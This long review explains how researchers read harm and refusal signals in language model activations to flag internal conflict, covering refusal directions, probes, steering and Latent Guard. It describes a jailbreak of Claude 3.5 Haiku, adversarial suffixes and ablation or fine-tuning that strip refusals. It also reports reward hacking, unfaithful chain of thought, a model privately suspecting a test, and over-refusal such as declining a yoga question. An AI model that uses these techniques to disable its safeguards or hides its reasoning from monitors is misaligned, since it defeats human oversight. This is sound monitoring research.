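# Detecting internal conflict in language models and using it to trigger deliberation

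## What internal conflict means in a language model and how it can be read

A language model is in internal conflict when two measurable signals inside it favour incompatible outputs at the same time. For example, one signal may mark a request as harmful while another pushes the model towards answering it. Researchers can measure these signals if they have access to the model's internal computation. When the signals disagree, a system built around the model could trigger further reasoning or send the case to a second checker before the model answers or acts.

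*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), from Claude's developer Anthropic, describes one such case. Researchers tested Claude 3.5 Haiku with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to make a model give a response its developer trained it to refuse. The prompt hid a dangerous word in the first letters of unrelated words and asked the model to act on it. Claude spelled out the hidden word and started on the instructions. The researchers traced the computation and found that the model had recognised the request as dangerous well before it stopped. It kept writing partly because of a group of internal features (patterns of activity that the researchers had matched to recognisable concepts) that favour grammatical, self-consistent text. The model switched to a refusal only after completing a sentence.

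Tracing of this kind is far too slow for live traffic. The researchers needed a few hours to understand the model's computation on a prompt of a few dozen words, and even then the method captured only a fraction of it. A practical detector has to be cruder. It reduces the model's internal state to one or two numbers for every request.

### Activations and where to read them

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Every layer adds to the numbers in each list the output of an attention step, which draws in information from earlier tokens, and the output of a feed-forward network, which works on that token alone. The list is therefore a running sum, which engineers call the residual stream. An activation is the value of that sum at one layer for one token. After the last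 layer, the model converts the final token's activation into a probability for every token that could come next. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) worked with three open models of 32 or 48 layers, in which each activation holds several thousand numbers.

The choice of token matters. Each activation reflects only its own token and those before it, so none can reflect the whole request until the last token of the user's instruction. A few fixed tokens, the same for every request, then close the user's turn and open the model's. The model picks the first word of its reply from the activation at the last of these. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, therefore took readings at the last token of the instruction, where the model has just processed the request, and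 at the last token before the reply, where the activation may also encode a plan to answer or refuse. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, had linked harmfulness to the first position and refusal to the second.

### From a list of numbers to a score

The simplest way to find a property in activations is to collect examples with it and examples without it, average each group, and subtract:

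v = mean(activations on class A) − mean(activations on class B)

The resulting vector, v, is a direction in activation space along which the property varies. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) computed such a direction for refusal from just 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. To score a new activation, one projects it onto v by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the products, usually after scaling v to length 1.

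Suppose each activation had three numbers instead of several thousand. Two harmful requests produce (4, 1, 0) and (6, 1, 2), and their mean is (5, 1, 1). Two harmless requests produce (0, 4, 2) and (2, 4, 0), and their mean is (1, 4, 1). Subtracting the harmless mean from the harmful mean gives v = (4, −3, 0). Its length is 5, so the scaled direction is (0.8, −0.6, 0). A new request with activation (4, 2, 7) scores 0.8 × 4 − 0.6 × 2 + 0 × 7 = 2.0. The harmful mean scores 3.4 and the harmless mean −1.6, so the halfway point is 0.9 and the new request falls on the harmful side. Its third number, 7, is large but doesn't affect the score because the two classes have the same average there.

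A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains to predict a property from activations. A linear probe also uses a direction and a projection, but training chooses its weights to separate the classes as well as possible, so its direction can differ from the difference in means. In the toy data, the second number is 1 for every harmful request and 4 for every harmless one, while the first number varies within each class. Although both methods sort the four examples perfectly, a probe trained for clean separation will put nearly all its weight on the second number, while the difference in means puts most of its weight on the first.

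In real data the classes overlap, and researchers need to measure how much. If we add a novelist's harmless question about poisons to the toy set, with activation (6, 3, 0) and a score of 3.0, the harmless requests score −2.4, −0.8 and 3.0, and the harmful ones score 2.6 and 4.2. The harmful request scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one harmful and one harmless request. This fraction, 5/6 or about 0.83, is the AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. The AUROC is 0.5 for a score with no information and 1 for a perfect one.

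AUROC measures how well a detector ranks cases, but an alarm also needs a threshold. At a threshold of 2, the toy detector catches both harmful requests but also flags the novelist, one of the three harmless cases. Its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless cases it flags, is therefore one in three. At a threshold of 3.5, it no longer flags the novelist, but it misses one of the two harmful requests.

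### Whether the model uses the signal

A direction can predict a model's behaviour without helping to cause it. Researchers test for a causal role by changing the activation and letting the model continue. Steering adds the direction to the activation. In the toy example, adding v changes (4, 2, 7) to (8, −1, 7) and raises the score from 2 to 7. Ablation subtracts the activation's component along the direction, which changes (4, 2, 7) to (2.4, 3.2, 7) and lowers the score to 0. If steering towards a property produces the matching behaviour and ablation removes it, the model probably relies on that direction. Arditi and colleagues ran both tests for refusal.

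A large enough push in any direction will change a model's output, so these tests need controls. For a direction that tracks whether a model's answer is correct, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a shift of 9.1 percentage points between steering fully one way and fully the other. A random direction of the same size gave −0.8 points and an orthogonal one −0.3, neither distinguishable from zero. The tests also need a check for broken text, which an automatic score can miss. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct while giving it contradictory formatting instructions. At one setting, the outputs scored 0.276 on an automatic checker even though 98.3% of them were repetition loops.

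The best direction for reading a property is often a poor choice for changing it. Sadeghi and Becker built a continuous range of directions from a probe tuned for separation to the plain difference in means, and compared them at equal disturbance to unrelated text. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference in means than the best direction for probing in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, by contrast, the difference in means separated the cases best but steered badly, causing refusals and repetition, while an average of four separately trained probes steered well. The two papers conflict on which direction to steer along, but in both, the directions that read a property best were not the ones that steered best.

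How easily a direction can be read still partly predicts how reliably steering along it works. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), steering along the line between two classes' means changed the model's behaviour more reliably when the classes were more clearly separated along that line.

How much this matters depends on the purpose. An alarm only has to predict, and a signal that the model doesn't use may do that well. The claim that two signals *favour* incompatible outputs is causal, so a high AUROC is not enough to support it.

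### What counts as a conflict

The definition requires two signals that researchers can measure separately. Both may come from activations, or one may come from the model's output probabilities or from what it writes. "Conflict" here means a mismatch between the measured signals and does not imply that the model experiences anything. Psychologists who study conflict monitoring in people can similarly measure competition between responses without asking how it feels.

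A hard choice in the prompt does not by itself produce a conflict in the model. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct choose between pursuing an assigned goal and avoiding harm. A preference taken from the model's output probabilities almost perfectly predicted its later action. By that measure, at least, a detector would have found a clear preference before the model acted and no disagreement between signals.

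Anthropic's jailbreak example shows a conflict between recognition and action, in which an internal signal marks a request as harmful but the model complies. The opposite also occurs. Zhao and colleagues found that a model can refuse a harmless request, which is called over-refusal, while its internal signal marks the request as harmless. The same pattern may occur in agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, where a model earns a good score in a way the task's designers did not intend. Goodfire is an interpretability company with products to sell, and "know" is a strong word for this result. The signal could mark the cheating as wrong or only mark a familiar kind of shortcut, and it conflicts with the action only if it marks the cheating as wrong.

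A model's first judgement can also disagree with its written reasoning. Many models write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the final answer. This text can be an inaccurate account of how the model reached its answer, although readers naturally take it as accurate. When Anthropic asked Claude for the cosine of a large number, which it could not easily calculate, Claude wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one in its activations. When given a hint about the answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards, writing intermediate steps that would lead to the hinted value.

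Finally, one candidate answer can compete with another. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-choice questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added a sentence before each question suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%. When they turned down a single internal feature linked to refusal, accuracy rose back to 93%. Anthropic asks readers to treat these results like preliminary findings at a lab meeting, but the recovery is persuasive evidence that the model still had access to the right answers when it gave wrong ones.

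Two signals are only useful for this purpose if they really are two. Mishra and colleagues write any harm score as a mixture:

score = a × judgement + b × plan + noise

Here "judgement" stands for features of the request that bear on harm, "plan" stands for the model's inclination to refuse, and a and b stand for how much of each the score contains. Ordinary requests don't let us tell the two parts apart, because models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones. When judgement and plan conflict, a score with a large b fails. A persuasive framing that makes the model less likely to refuse also lowers the harm score, so the detector misses the conflict.

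The authors test this by taking prompts that one model refuses and another answers, and checking whether each model's score matches its own decision. A score that reflects only the request can't match both decisions, because both models received the same request. The authors acknowledge that a score reflecting a plan to refuse that all the models share would also pass the test.

### From a reading to a response

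The proposed pipeline for acting on conflicts has four steps. A *reading* takes activations from chosen layers and tokens while the model runs. A *score* combines the readings into one number. A *threshold* determines which cases go ahead. If the score passes the threshold, the *response* is to reason further, send the case to another classifier or model, send it to a person, or stop.

Reading a model's activations takes little extra compute, since the model produces them anyway. Choosing when to read them is harder. A reading at the end of the user's instruction gives a score before the model starts writing, when an intervention does the most good. But in the jailbreak Anthropic studied, the dangerous word did not appear until the model had spelled it out, so a single reading at the end of the prompt might well have come too early. Catching that case would require readings throughout the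 reply.

A conflict score that requires both high harmfulness and low refusal would be sounder than one that subtracts refusal from harmfulness. Suppose both are measured on a common scale, with 0 as the average. With subtraction, a request at +2 for harmfulness and −1.5 for refusal gets a conflict score of 3.5, which seems right. But a plainly innocent request at −1 for harmfulness and −4 for refusal gets 3, even though there is no conflict and the model is just very ready to answer.

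That requirement also separates a conflict detector from a detector of harmful content. Companies already run harmful-content detectors alongside their models, while conflict detectors exist mostly in research papers. The guard that Zhao and colleagues propose reads the model's harmfulness signal and can cut off the reply when the signal is high, whether or not the model was going to refuse. A conflict detector would leave refusals alone and reserve deliberation, which takes more compute, for requests that the model seems to mark as harmful but is about to answer anyway. It would miss a jailbreak that disguises a request so well that no harm signal appears, because the two readings would then agree.

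### Why the written reasoning may not be enough

Reading a model's chain of thought is easier than reading its activations, and it needs no probes. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommended it as one safety method among several, but warned that the opportunity to monitor chains of thought might be fragile. The *Technical primer* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes monitoring in general as a way to trigger automated safeguards or human review. It also cautions that some of the most useful techniques could degrade as AI develops.

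There are now signs that the written reasoning of leading companies' models is showing less of their thinking. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that as models improve, more of their thinking may take place without appearing in the text, and gives this as one reason for the shift by Anthropic's interpretability team towards near-term safety work. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor through its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey concludes that white-box monitoring, which inspects activations directly, has become more urgent.

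Anthropic has found information in a model's activations that was missing from its text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from that description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions suggested that the model sometimes believed it was being tested but didn't write this down. In one scenario, the model declined an opportunity for blackmail. According to Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* post, its written reasoning expressed no suspicion, but the description of its activations referred to the scenario as "constructed" and "designed to manipulate me". The training rewards descriptions that help the second copy rebuild the activation but doesn't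 directly reward truth, so the researchers checked their case studies with other methods.

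## The refusal direction and what it does and does not measure

To catch a model that represents a request as harmful but is about to comply, a detector needs a measure of whether the model will refuse. The obvious candidate is the refusal direction, whose strength predicts and influences whether a model declines a request. Arditi and colleagues found one in each of 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Later researchers agree that the direction controls refusal but disagree about what it represents.

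### The original experiments

Arditi and colleagues took harmful instructions from four collections used to test safety training, and harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. They computed the difference in means between the harmful and harmless instructions at every layer and at each of the fixed tokens after the instruction, which gave them many candidate directions for each model. They kept the candidate that did most to stop refusals when removed and to cause them when added, while changing little else. So they chose the direction for its effect on refusal, even though the prompts they computed it from differ in harm.

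The direction passed both causal tests. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. When the researchers removed the direction, the models refused far fewer, and a separate safety classifier judged many of their replies unsafe. When the researchers added the direction, the models declined harmless requests too. When asked for three benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that it couldn't provide them because yoga can be dangerous.

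Removing the refusal direction did little other damage. In the largest model of each family, scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, changed by at most 1.4 percentage points. Scores on TruthfulQA fell consistently, but that test includes questions about conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to what models refuse. The Llama-2 models also still mostly avoided harmful content when their standing instructions told them to, and Arditi and colleagues suspect this is because removal left the ability to follow instructions intact.

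The forum post *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* describes the mechanism that these results suggest. The early and middle layers compute whether to refuse. The middle layers then write the result into the residual stream along the refusal direction, and attention spreads it across tokens. Later layers read this signal and, if it is strong, produce the text of a refusal. Arditi and colleagues mainly tested the second stage.

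The post investigates the first stage in Gemma-2-2b-it. The researchers calculated which changes at an early layer would most increase the later refusal signal, then matched those changes to features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a short list of active features from a large dictionary. For a prompt asking how to test the effect of a new bacterium in a laboratory, which the model normally answers, features for death and infectious disease ranked near the top. When the researchers turned up the infectious-disease feature, the model refused and mentioned a potentially dangerous pathogen. For a question about getting a client to pay, the features included one for scams. This was a short project with three handwritten borderline prompts, so it is weak evidence of how often refusal works this way. But it shows that judgements about content can feed the refusal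 signal, which makes the signal a product of those judgements rather than a direct measure of them.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests unrelated to harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal and non-compliance in three open models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. The categories include hate speech, help with crime, requests too incomplete to answer, tasks the model can't perform, questions that treat the model as a person, and harmless requests that sound harmful.

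They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. In Gemma-2-9B, typical values were 0.4 to 0.6. The directions for hate speech and help with crime had a similarity of 0.92, while those for incomplete requests and harmless requests that sound harmful had a similarity of −0.06. In a space of several thousand dimensions, two random directions almost always have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. A value of 0.5 therefore means that two directions have a lot in common but are clearly distinct.

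Some of that overlap may come from the method. For ten of the 11 categories, the researchers subtracted the average of the same pool of harmless prompts. This can make unrelated categories look similar. If the averages of three sets of prompts lay equally far from a common centre in perpendicular directions, subtracting the third average from each of the other two would still give a cosine of 0.5. One safety category gives some reason to worry about this. Its harmful prompts came from the same dataset as the harmless pool, so differences between datasets were less likely to affect the result. Its cosines with the four categories unrelated to safety were only 0.13 to 0.31, compared with 0.42 to 0.56 for hate speech.

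The directions were much harder to tell apart when Joad and colleagues used them to steer the model. Their test set had 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each. Steering Gemma along any of the 11 directions made it refuse 92–100% of the harmful prompts and 93–100% of the harmless ones. The model became more likely to refuse but no better at telling the two groups apart, which the researchers compare to a single control knob.

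The comparison is less striking than it sounds, because differences are hard to see when a model refuses nearly everything. At moderate strengths, the safety directions raised refusals faster than the others, although both kinds followed the same general trade-off. One exception was the direction for incomplete requests in Qwen, where steering left refusals almost unchanged, at 50% and 47%.

The choice of direction more clearly affected how the model refused. Some directions made Gemma stress that it isn't human, and others produced short expressions of confusion or warnings about illegality. To check that this didn't just reflect the topics of the prompts, the researchers rewrote safety prompts to keep the same subject but invite the model to say it was unable to help. With a direction rebuilt from the new prompts, the number of refusals that cited inability or the model's nature rose from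 6 to 26 out of 50. Three other rewrites had smaller effects, and two had none.

Two other studies connect the direction to wording. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) added a harmful-content direction while Gemma-2-9B answered prompts about itself that it already refused. The model still refused, but its safety vocabulary rose from 2.55 to 10.37 words per 100 tokens. Adding random directions of the same size gave 1.13 to 2.16. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that the refusal direction in a small model consisted of features tied to style. Only the feature that produces the opening word "As" had a causal effect. A reading taken just before the reply may therefore reflect the first words of a refusal as much as the decision to refuse.

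### A shared core

Joad and colleagues use sparse autoencoders to explain the single knob. For each category, they ranked features by how much more often each was active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. At one middle layer of Gemma, any two categories shared at least 767 of their top 1,000 features, out of a dictionary of 16,384, compared with about 61 expected by chance. Many of the features in these lists probably barely separate the two groups of prompts, since the researchers needed only ten per category for steering. Still, they found a core of features that recur across categories and a tail of specialised ones, such as those for legal disclaimers or requests to transcribe audio. On this account, each refusal direction is a different mixture of core and tail, and steering along any of them strengthens the core features, which make the model refuse, while the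 tail influences the style of the refusal.

The removal tests only partly support this. When the researchers removed a safety-derived direction from Gemma, the model refused between 0% and 15% of the prompts it had originally refused in the safety categories. In the four categories unrelated to safety, it still refused 34% to 45%, so those refusals must depend partly on something else.

The main evidence for the shared core is a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories. The paper reports that this direction stopped 70% to 87% of refusals across the three models. However, its appendix attributes those figures to other mixtures, each the best performer for its model, and the plain mixture averaged only 35% to 46%. That is still well above the roughly 14% that the best single-category direction achieved in Gemma. The 14% figure is hard to reconcile with the near-complete loss of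 safety refusals in the earlier test, unless the safety direction there came from different prompts. How much of refusal a direction captures evidently depends heavily on the examples used to compute it.

### Refusing because of harm and declining because of ignorance

A model may refuse because a request is harmful or because a question has no answer, such as who wrote an invented novel. If the same direction represents both kinds of refusal, a high reading could indicate either. Three studies from 2026 tested whether it does and reached different answers.

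In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), Son, Kim and colleagues built 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. Each set contained a request the model should decline for lack of knowledge, one it should decline for safety, and a harmless, answerable version of each. For example, a set might ask for the phone number of a fictional person and that of a real private person. In *Two Refusals or One?*, Aaliyan computed both directions mainly in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested whether removing one affected the other. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa compared harmful requests with questions about fictional entities and with ambiguous questions, mostly in Qwen3-4B.

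| Study | Cosine between the safety and knowledge directions | Effect of one on the other |
|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer of closest agreement | A probe trained on safety refusals sorted 80% to 86% of knowledge cases correctly; the reverse gave 58% to 63% |
| Aaliyan | 0.05 on average, 0.18 at most | Removing the safety direction cut safety refusals from 98% to 16%, while declining for lack of knowledge went from 82% to 88%, within the margin of error |
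| Itai and colleagues | 0.19 between the most effective directions | Subtracting the safety direction led the model to invent an actress for a fictional character |

Son and colleagues argue that the model first commits to refusing and then specifies why. In their data, the two kinds of refusal share a large component through much of the network. The part specific to missing knowledge separates sharply only in the last layers, where one side of the contrast favours words such as "presently" and the other favours words such as "illegal" and "privacy". Aaliyan's results, by contrast, suggest two largely separate mechanisms.

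The choice of layer doesn't explain the disagreement, since even Aaliyan's highest cosine is far below the lowest that Son and colleagues report. The prompts are a more likely cause. The topics in Son and colleagues' dataset include personal data, forged documents and cybersecurity abuse, so even a question about a fictional target may raise safety concerns. They also kept only sets in which all six of their models refused and answered as intended, which leaves out the unclear cases. If the prompts are the cause, their figures overstate the overlap for ordinary factual questions. But complete separation is doubtful too, because the safety direction in Itai and colleagues' experiment changed how the model handled missing knowledge, even though it had only a modest cosine with the knowledge direction.

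Because of this lopsided transfer, a probe trained on safety refusals will also respond to many cases in which the model doesn't know the answer. If a detector's builders interpret the probe's output as a sign of harm, those cases will look like false alarms.

### More than one route to refusal

Arditi and colleagues removed the direction at every layer and every token, so their test can't show whether any particular layer was essential. Later work suggests that models have backup features for refusal. Joad and colleagues cite work by Prakash and colleagues on "hydra" features, which stay inactive unless something suppresses earlier refusal features. A model with such features can lose the refusal signal at one stage and recover it at a later one.

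*Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) found that, in four models, 28% to 48% of the upstream components were enough to reproduce 88% to 101% of the full steering effect. In two of those models, the remaining components could also weakly steer refusal on their own. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) found something similar in model weights. Two methods for selecting the 1% of weights most relevant to refusal agreed on only 3% to 6% of their combined choices, yet either selection was enough to install refusal.

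Refusal is also redundant across directions. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports several directions in Gemma 2 2B that control refusal independently of the difference-in-means direction. Removing either the first of these or the original direction barely changed the reading along the other. Directions found later in the search were less effective, so their number may be limited. This redundancy is a more serious problem for a detector than redundancy across layers. A detector can easily read several layers, but a reading along one direction may stay low while the model refuses through another.

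### Danger or phrasing

More basically, the direction may track imperative phrasing instead of danger. Collections of harmful prompts contain many blunt commands to write a tutorial or give instructions. If the harmless prompts are phrased differently, the difference in means will also reflect phrasing. A detector built on it might then flag a harmless command and miss a dangerous request written as a description.

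There is good reason to worry that a refusal direction partly captures superficial differences between prompts. *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that probes for malicious inputs relied largely on instructional phrasing and trigger words, and did poorly once the researchers controlled for such patterns. The study tested probes rather than refusal directions, but researchers usually compute both by contrasting harmful and harmless prompts. Itai and colleagues point out that earlier refusal research took these two sets of prompts from separately collected datasets, so the direction could reflect any difference between the datasets.

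One way to test the objection is to vary phrasing and content separately, with harmful and harmless versions of both commands and statements. If the reading changed much more between commands and statements than between harmful and harmless content, that would support the objection only weakly, because a statement doesn't ask for anything. The model has nothing to refuse, so a good refusal signal should be low for statements. The test would also have to use the direction that Arditi and colleagues' method produces, because a direction computed from reply phrases such as "I can't" and "Of course" would almost inevitably pick up differences in style.

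Itai and colleagues provide a better control by keeping the sentence structure fixed and changing only the action and its object. For example, a request for a tutorial on picking a front-door lock became a request for one on drafting a weekly meal plan. Both are commands with the same structure, so the phrasing cancels out in the subtraction. The direction computed from 64 such pairs still controlled refusal, and did so more strongly than a direction from unmatched datasets. Random vectors had no effect. If the original direction had worked only because of imperative phrasing, matching the phrasing should have removed the effect.

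An experiment by Arditi and colleagues also counts against the objection. They added an adversarial suffix, a string of text optimised to defeat refusal, to 128 harmful instructions for Qwen 1.8B. The refusal reading dropped to about the level of harmless instructions, but stayed high with random suffixes of the same length. The instructions were still commands and just as dangerous as before, so the reading can't depend on grammar alone and wasn't measuring danger. The experiment tested only one suffix on one small model, but the result fits the view that the direction represents the model's inclination to refuse.

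The role of alarming words is still unclear. In Itai and colleagues' pairs, the harmful meaning and the harmful words change together, and they tested the direction only on pairs built the same way. In an example from Joad and colleagues, the wording changed the model's response. The model gave a safety refusal to a question about erasing evidence from a crime scene, but asked for clarification when the question was about getting rid of "the stuff at the place" before anyone came.

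To determine what the direction responds to, researchers would need to vary grammatical form, alarming words and actual harm independently. Their prompts would include harmless questions with violent verbs, such as how to annihilate bed bugs, and harmful requests in bland language whose purpose is clear from context. They would then compute the direction from some of these prompts and test it on others that are constructed differently. None of these studies did all of this. The evidence so far rules out the claim that the direction responds only to imperative phrasing, but it doesn't show that the direction responds to harm independently of vocabulary.

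### What a high or low reading means

A high refusal reading is good evidence that the model is inclined to decline. The reason could be harm, missing information, a task beyond its abilities or a question it can't answer. The model could also be mistaken, as when a harmless request sounds harmful. So the reading can help predict a refusal, but it doesn't measure whether the refusal is justified.

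We can conclude even less from a low reading. A request for a cake recipe will usually produce one, but a dangerous request with an adversarial suffix can too. The format of a question can also matter. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) found weaker refusal readings in Llama-3.1-8B for hazardous multiple-choice questions than for open-ended ones that the model refused. Other directions can also produce refusal, so a model may still refuse when the reading is low.

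A weak tendency to refuse would produce the same intermediate reading as a strong one partly cancelled by something else, so the reading alone does not show a conflict between answering and refusing. Comparing it with the model's reply adds evidence, but the two are not independent, because the refusal direction helps produce the reply. If the model refuses despite a low reading, the refusal probably came from another mechanism that the detector does not measure.

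The most important case for safety is a request that the model represents as harmful but is about to answer. The refusal reading is low in this case, as it is for the cake recipe. Distinguishing the two would require a separate measure of harmfulness that stays high when the model's inclination to refuse falls.

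## Recognising harm without refusing

Zhao and colleagues looked for such a measure by comparing activations at the end of the user's instruction with those at the end of the whole prompt. Chat models refused far fewer harmful instructions when the researchers removed the fixed tokens after the instruction, even though both positions could in principle hold the same information about the request. The decision to refuse seemed to form in those few tokens, which raised the question of what the model had already represented before them.

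### What the two positions hold

The researchers sorted instructions with no jailbreak wording by whether they were harmful and whether the model refused them. The activations for harmful instructions that the model refused formed one reference cluster, and those for harmless instructions that it answered formed the other. For each case where the model misbehaved, by answering a harmful instruction or refusing a harmless one, they then checked which cluster its activations were closer to.

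At the end of the instruction, these cases clustered by harm. Harmful instructions that the model answered lay closer to other harmful ones, and harmless instructions that it refused lay closer to other harmless ones. At the end of the prompt, they clustered by behaviour, so a harmful instruction that the model was about to answer resembled a harmless one. None of the neighbouring tokens tested sorted both kinds of misbehaviour by harm in every model, as the last token of the instruction did.

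The clusters alone don't prove that the end of the prompt encodes refusal. As Zhao and colleagues point out, the model might represent harm at both positions but do so incorrectly at the later one. A harmful instruction would then fall among the harmless ones because the model had misclassified it there, and the model would answer it for the same reason.

Readings from a single token are also fragile. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) computed harm directions at the same position as a control for a study of refusal. In 71 of 75 runs, the readings could be explained by the instruction's last token. For example, if harmful instructions often end in a full stop and harmless ones in a question mark, a difference in means will pick that up. Even with the average for each last token removed, prompt scores still correlated fairly well between models trained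 on the same data, with a mean corrected correlation of 0.74 across 21 training recipes. That correlation could reflect harm or some other feature of the prompts.

### Asking the model about harm

Causal tests can resolve some of these doubts. In Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, yet adding either one to a harmless instruction makes the model refuse it, so counting refusals can't distinguish them. Zhao and colleagues designed a test called reply inversion, in which recognising harm and refusing should lead to opposite answers. They describe what a user wants and ask the model whether this could cause harm. The model must answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't.

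| What the user wants | Answer without steering | After steering along harmfulness | After adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| To make a cake | "No" | "Certainly" (direction added) | "No" |
| To make a bomb | "Certainly" | "No" (direction subtracted) | "No" |

The harmfulness direction makes a model refuse harmless instructions in ordinary use, but makes it answer "Certainly" here. A direction that only promoted the words of a refusal couldn't do both, so this is good evidence that the harmfulness direction changes how the model assesses the request.

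The refusal results are harder to interpret. For the cake, "No" could mean that the model's assessment stayed the same, or that steering pushed it towards a negative word. The "No" for the bomb suggests the second explanation, because a literal reading would mean that a stronger inclination to refuse had made the model judge bomb-making harmless.

A reader of the paper's forum post objected to calling these answers refusals. The earlier steering experiments counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "Sorry", but in reply inversion the "refusal rate" was the share of "No" answers. A model that answers "No" has still answered the question. To refuse, it would have to decline to say whether the request was harmful. The reader argued that the refusal direction had therefore failed to produce a refusal, which might undermine the claim that it mediates refusal at all.

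In their reply, Zhao and colleagues confirmed that they had counted "No" answers, because the prompt allowed only two answers. They said that "refusal direction" was mainly a functional name. Steering along it elicits tokens that mean refusal in context, which may be shallower than a decision to decline. They expected that without the forced choice, the model would sometimes ignore the question and decline, and sometimes answer something like "No".

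The objection doesn't affect the result for harmfulness, as the reader accepted, but it does weaken the claim that refusal steering doesn't change the model's assessment of harm. Neutral answers such as "A" and "B" would make a better test, since neither resembles a refusal. If refusal steering then changed neither the cake answer nor the bomb answer, the claim would be much stronger.

### Latent Guard

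Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness signal to build a detector called Latent Guard, which classifies a request by the cluster its activation falls into. They compared it with Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to classify unsafe content. On Qwen2, Latent Guard correctly classified 75% of persuasion prompts, which add arguments for answering a harmful request, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. The researchers describe Latent Guard as comparable to or better than Llama Guard 3 across the different jailbreak methods.

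The persuasion prompts were all harmful, so these percentages show the share each detector caught. Latent Guard missed a quarter of the prompts and Llama Guard 3 missed more than four in five. A detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%, so a detector also has to let harmless requests through. The researchers tested this with harmless instructions that the models wrongly refused, which a detector that merely copied the refusal decision would have flagged. They report that Latent Guard did particularly well on these instructions.

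Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions. They report that this reversed the models' behaviour but had "minimal impact" on the internal harmfulness signal. The fine-tuned models still represented the instructions as harmful while complying with them. One sentence in the researchers' forum summary mistakenly says the model still views the instructions as harmless.

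The researchers also found that harmfulness directions vary more between categories of risk than refusal directions do. They suggest this could help explain emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned to accept unsafe content in one area starts to behave unsafely in others. If fine-tuning mainly changes a refusal signal that many areas share, weakening it in one area would weaken it in the others too. They haven't tested this explanation. Because of this variation, a detector that uses a single harmfulness direction may work poorly for some kinds of harm.

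### When the signals arise in training

The fine-tuning result would make sense if a model learned about harm first and learned to refuse later. OLMo-3 is useful for checking this because its developer, Ai2, releases versions from different stages of training. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, tracked how moral content is represented in 25 versions of the 7-billion-parameter model. The measure combines directions from three datasets that contrast moral with neutral text, so it is broader than Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness direction.

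The model's representation of moral content formed early in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. After 1,000 steps, its cosine similarity with its fully trained form was already 0.869, and by the end of pretraining it was 0.999. The first stage of training the model as an assistant rotated the representation by about 40 degrees, and the later stages barely changed it. A probe built on the pretrained model would therefore need refitting for the assistant, even though the assistant still represents moral content.

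Refusal developed later than the recognition of harm. The pretrained model had a weak precursor of the refusal direction, but its cosine with the finished direction was only 0.155. Unrelated directions, drawn to match the spread of the model's activations, rarely had a cosine above 0.07. The similarity didn't grow across the 13 versions of the model that Reblitz-Richardson checked from late in pretraining. Assistant training seems to build most of the refusal direction, which may be why later fine-tuning can undo refusal and leave the recognition of harm mostly intact.

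One weakness in the evidence for early moral content is that a probe for it was 100% accurate in every version, including very early ones, which suggests the task was easy. Even a barely trained network gives different words different activations, so a probe can separate two sets of texts by vocabulary alone. Stable vocabulary could also partly explain why the directions were stable.

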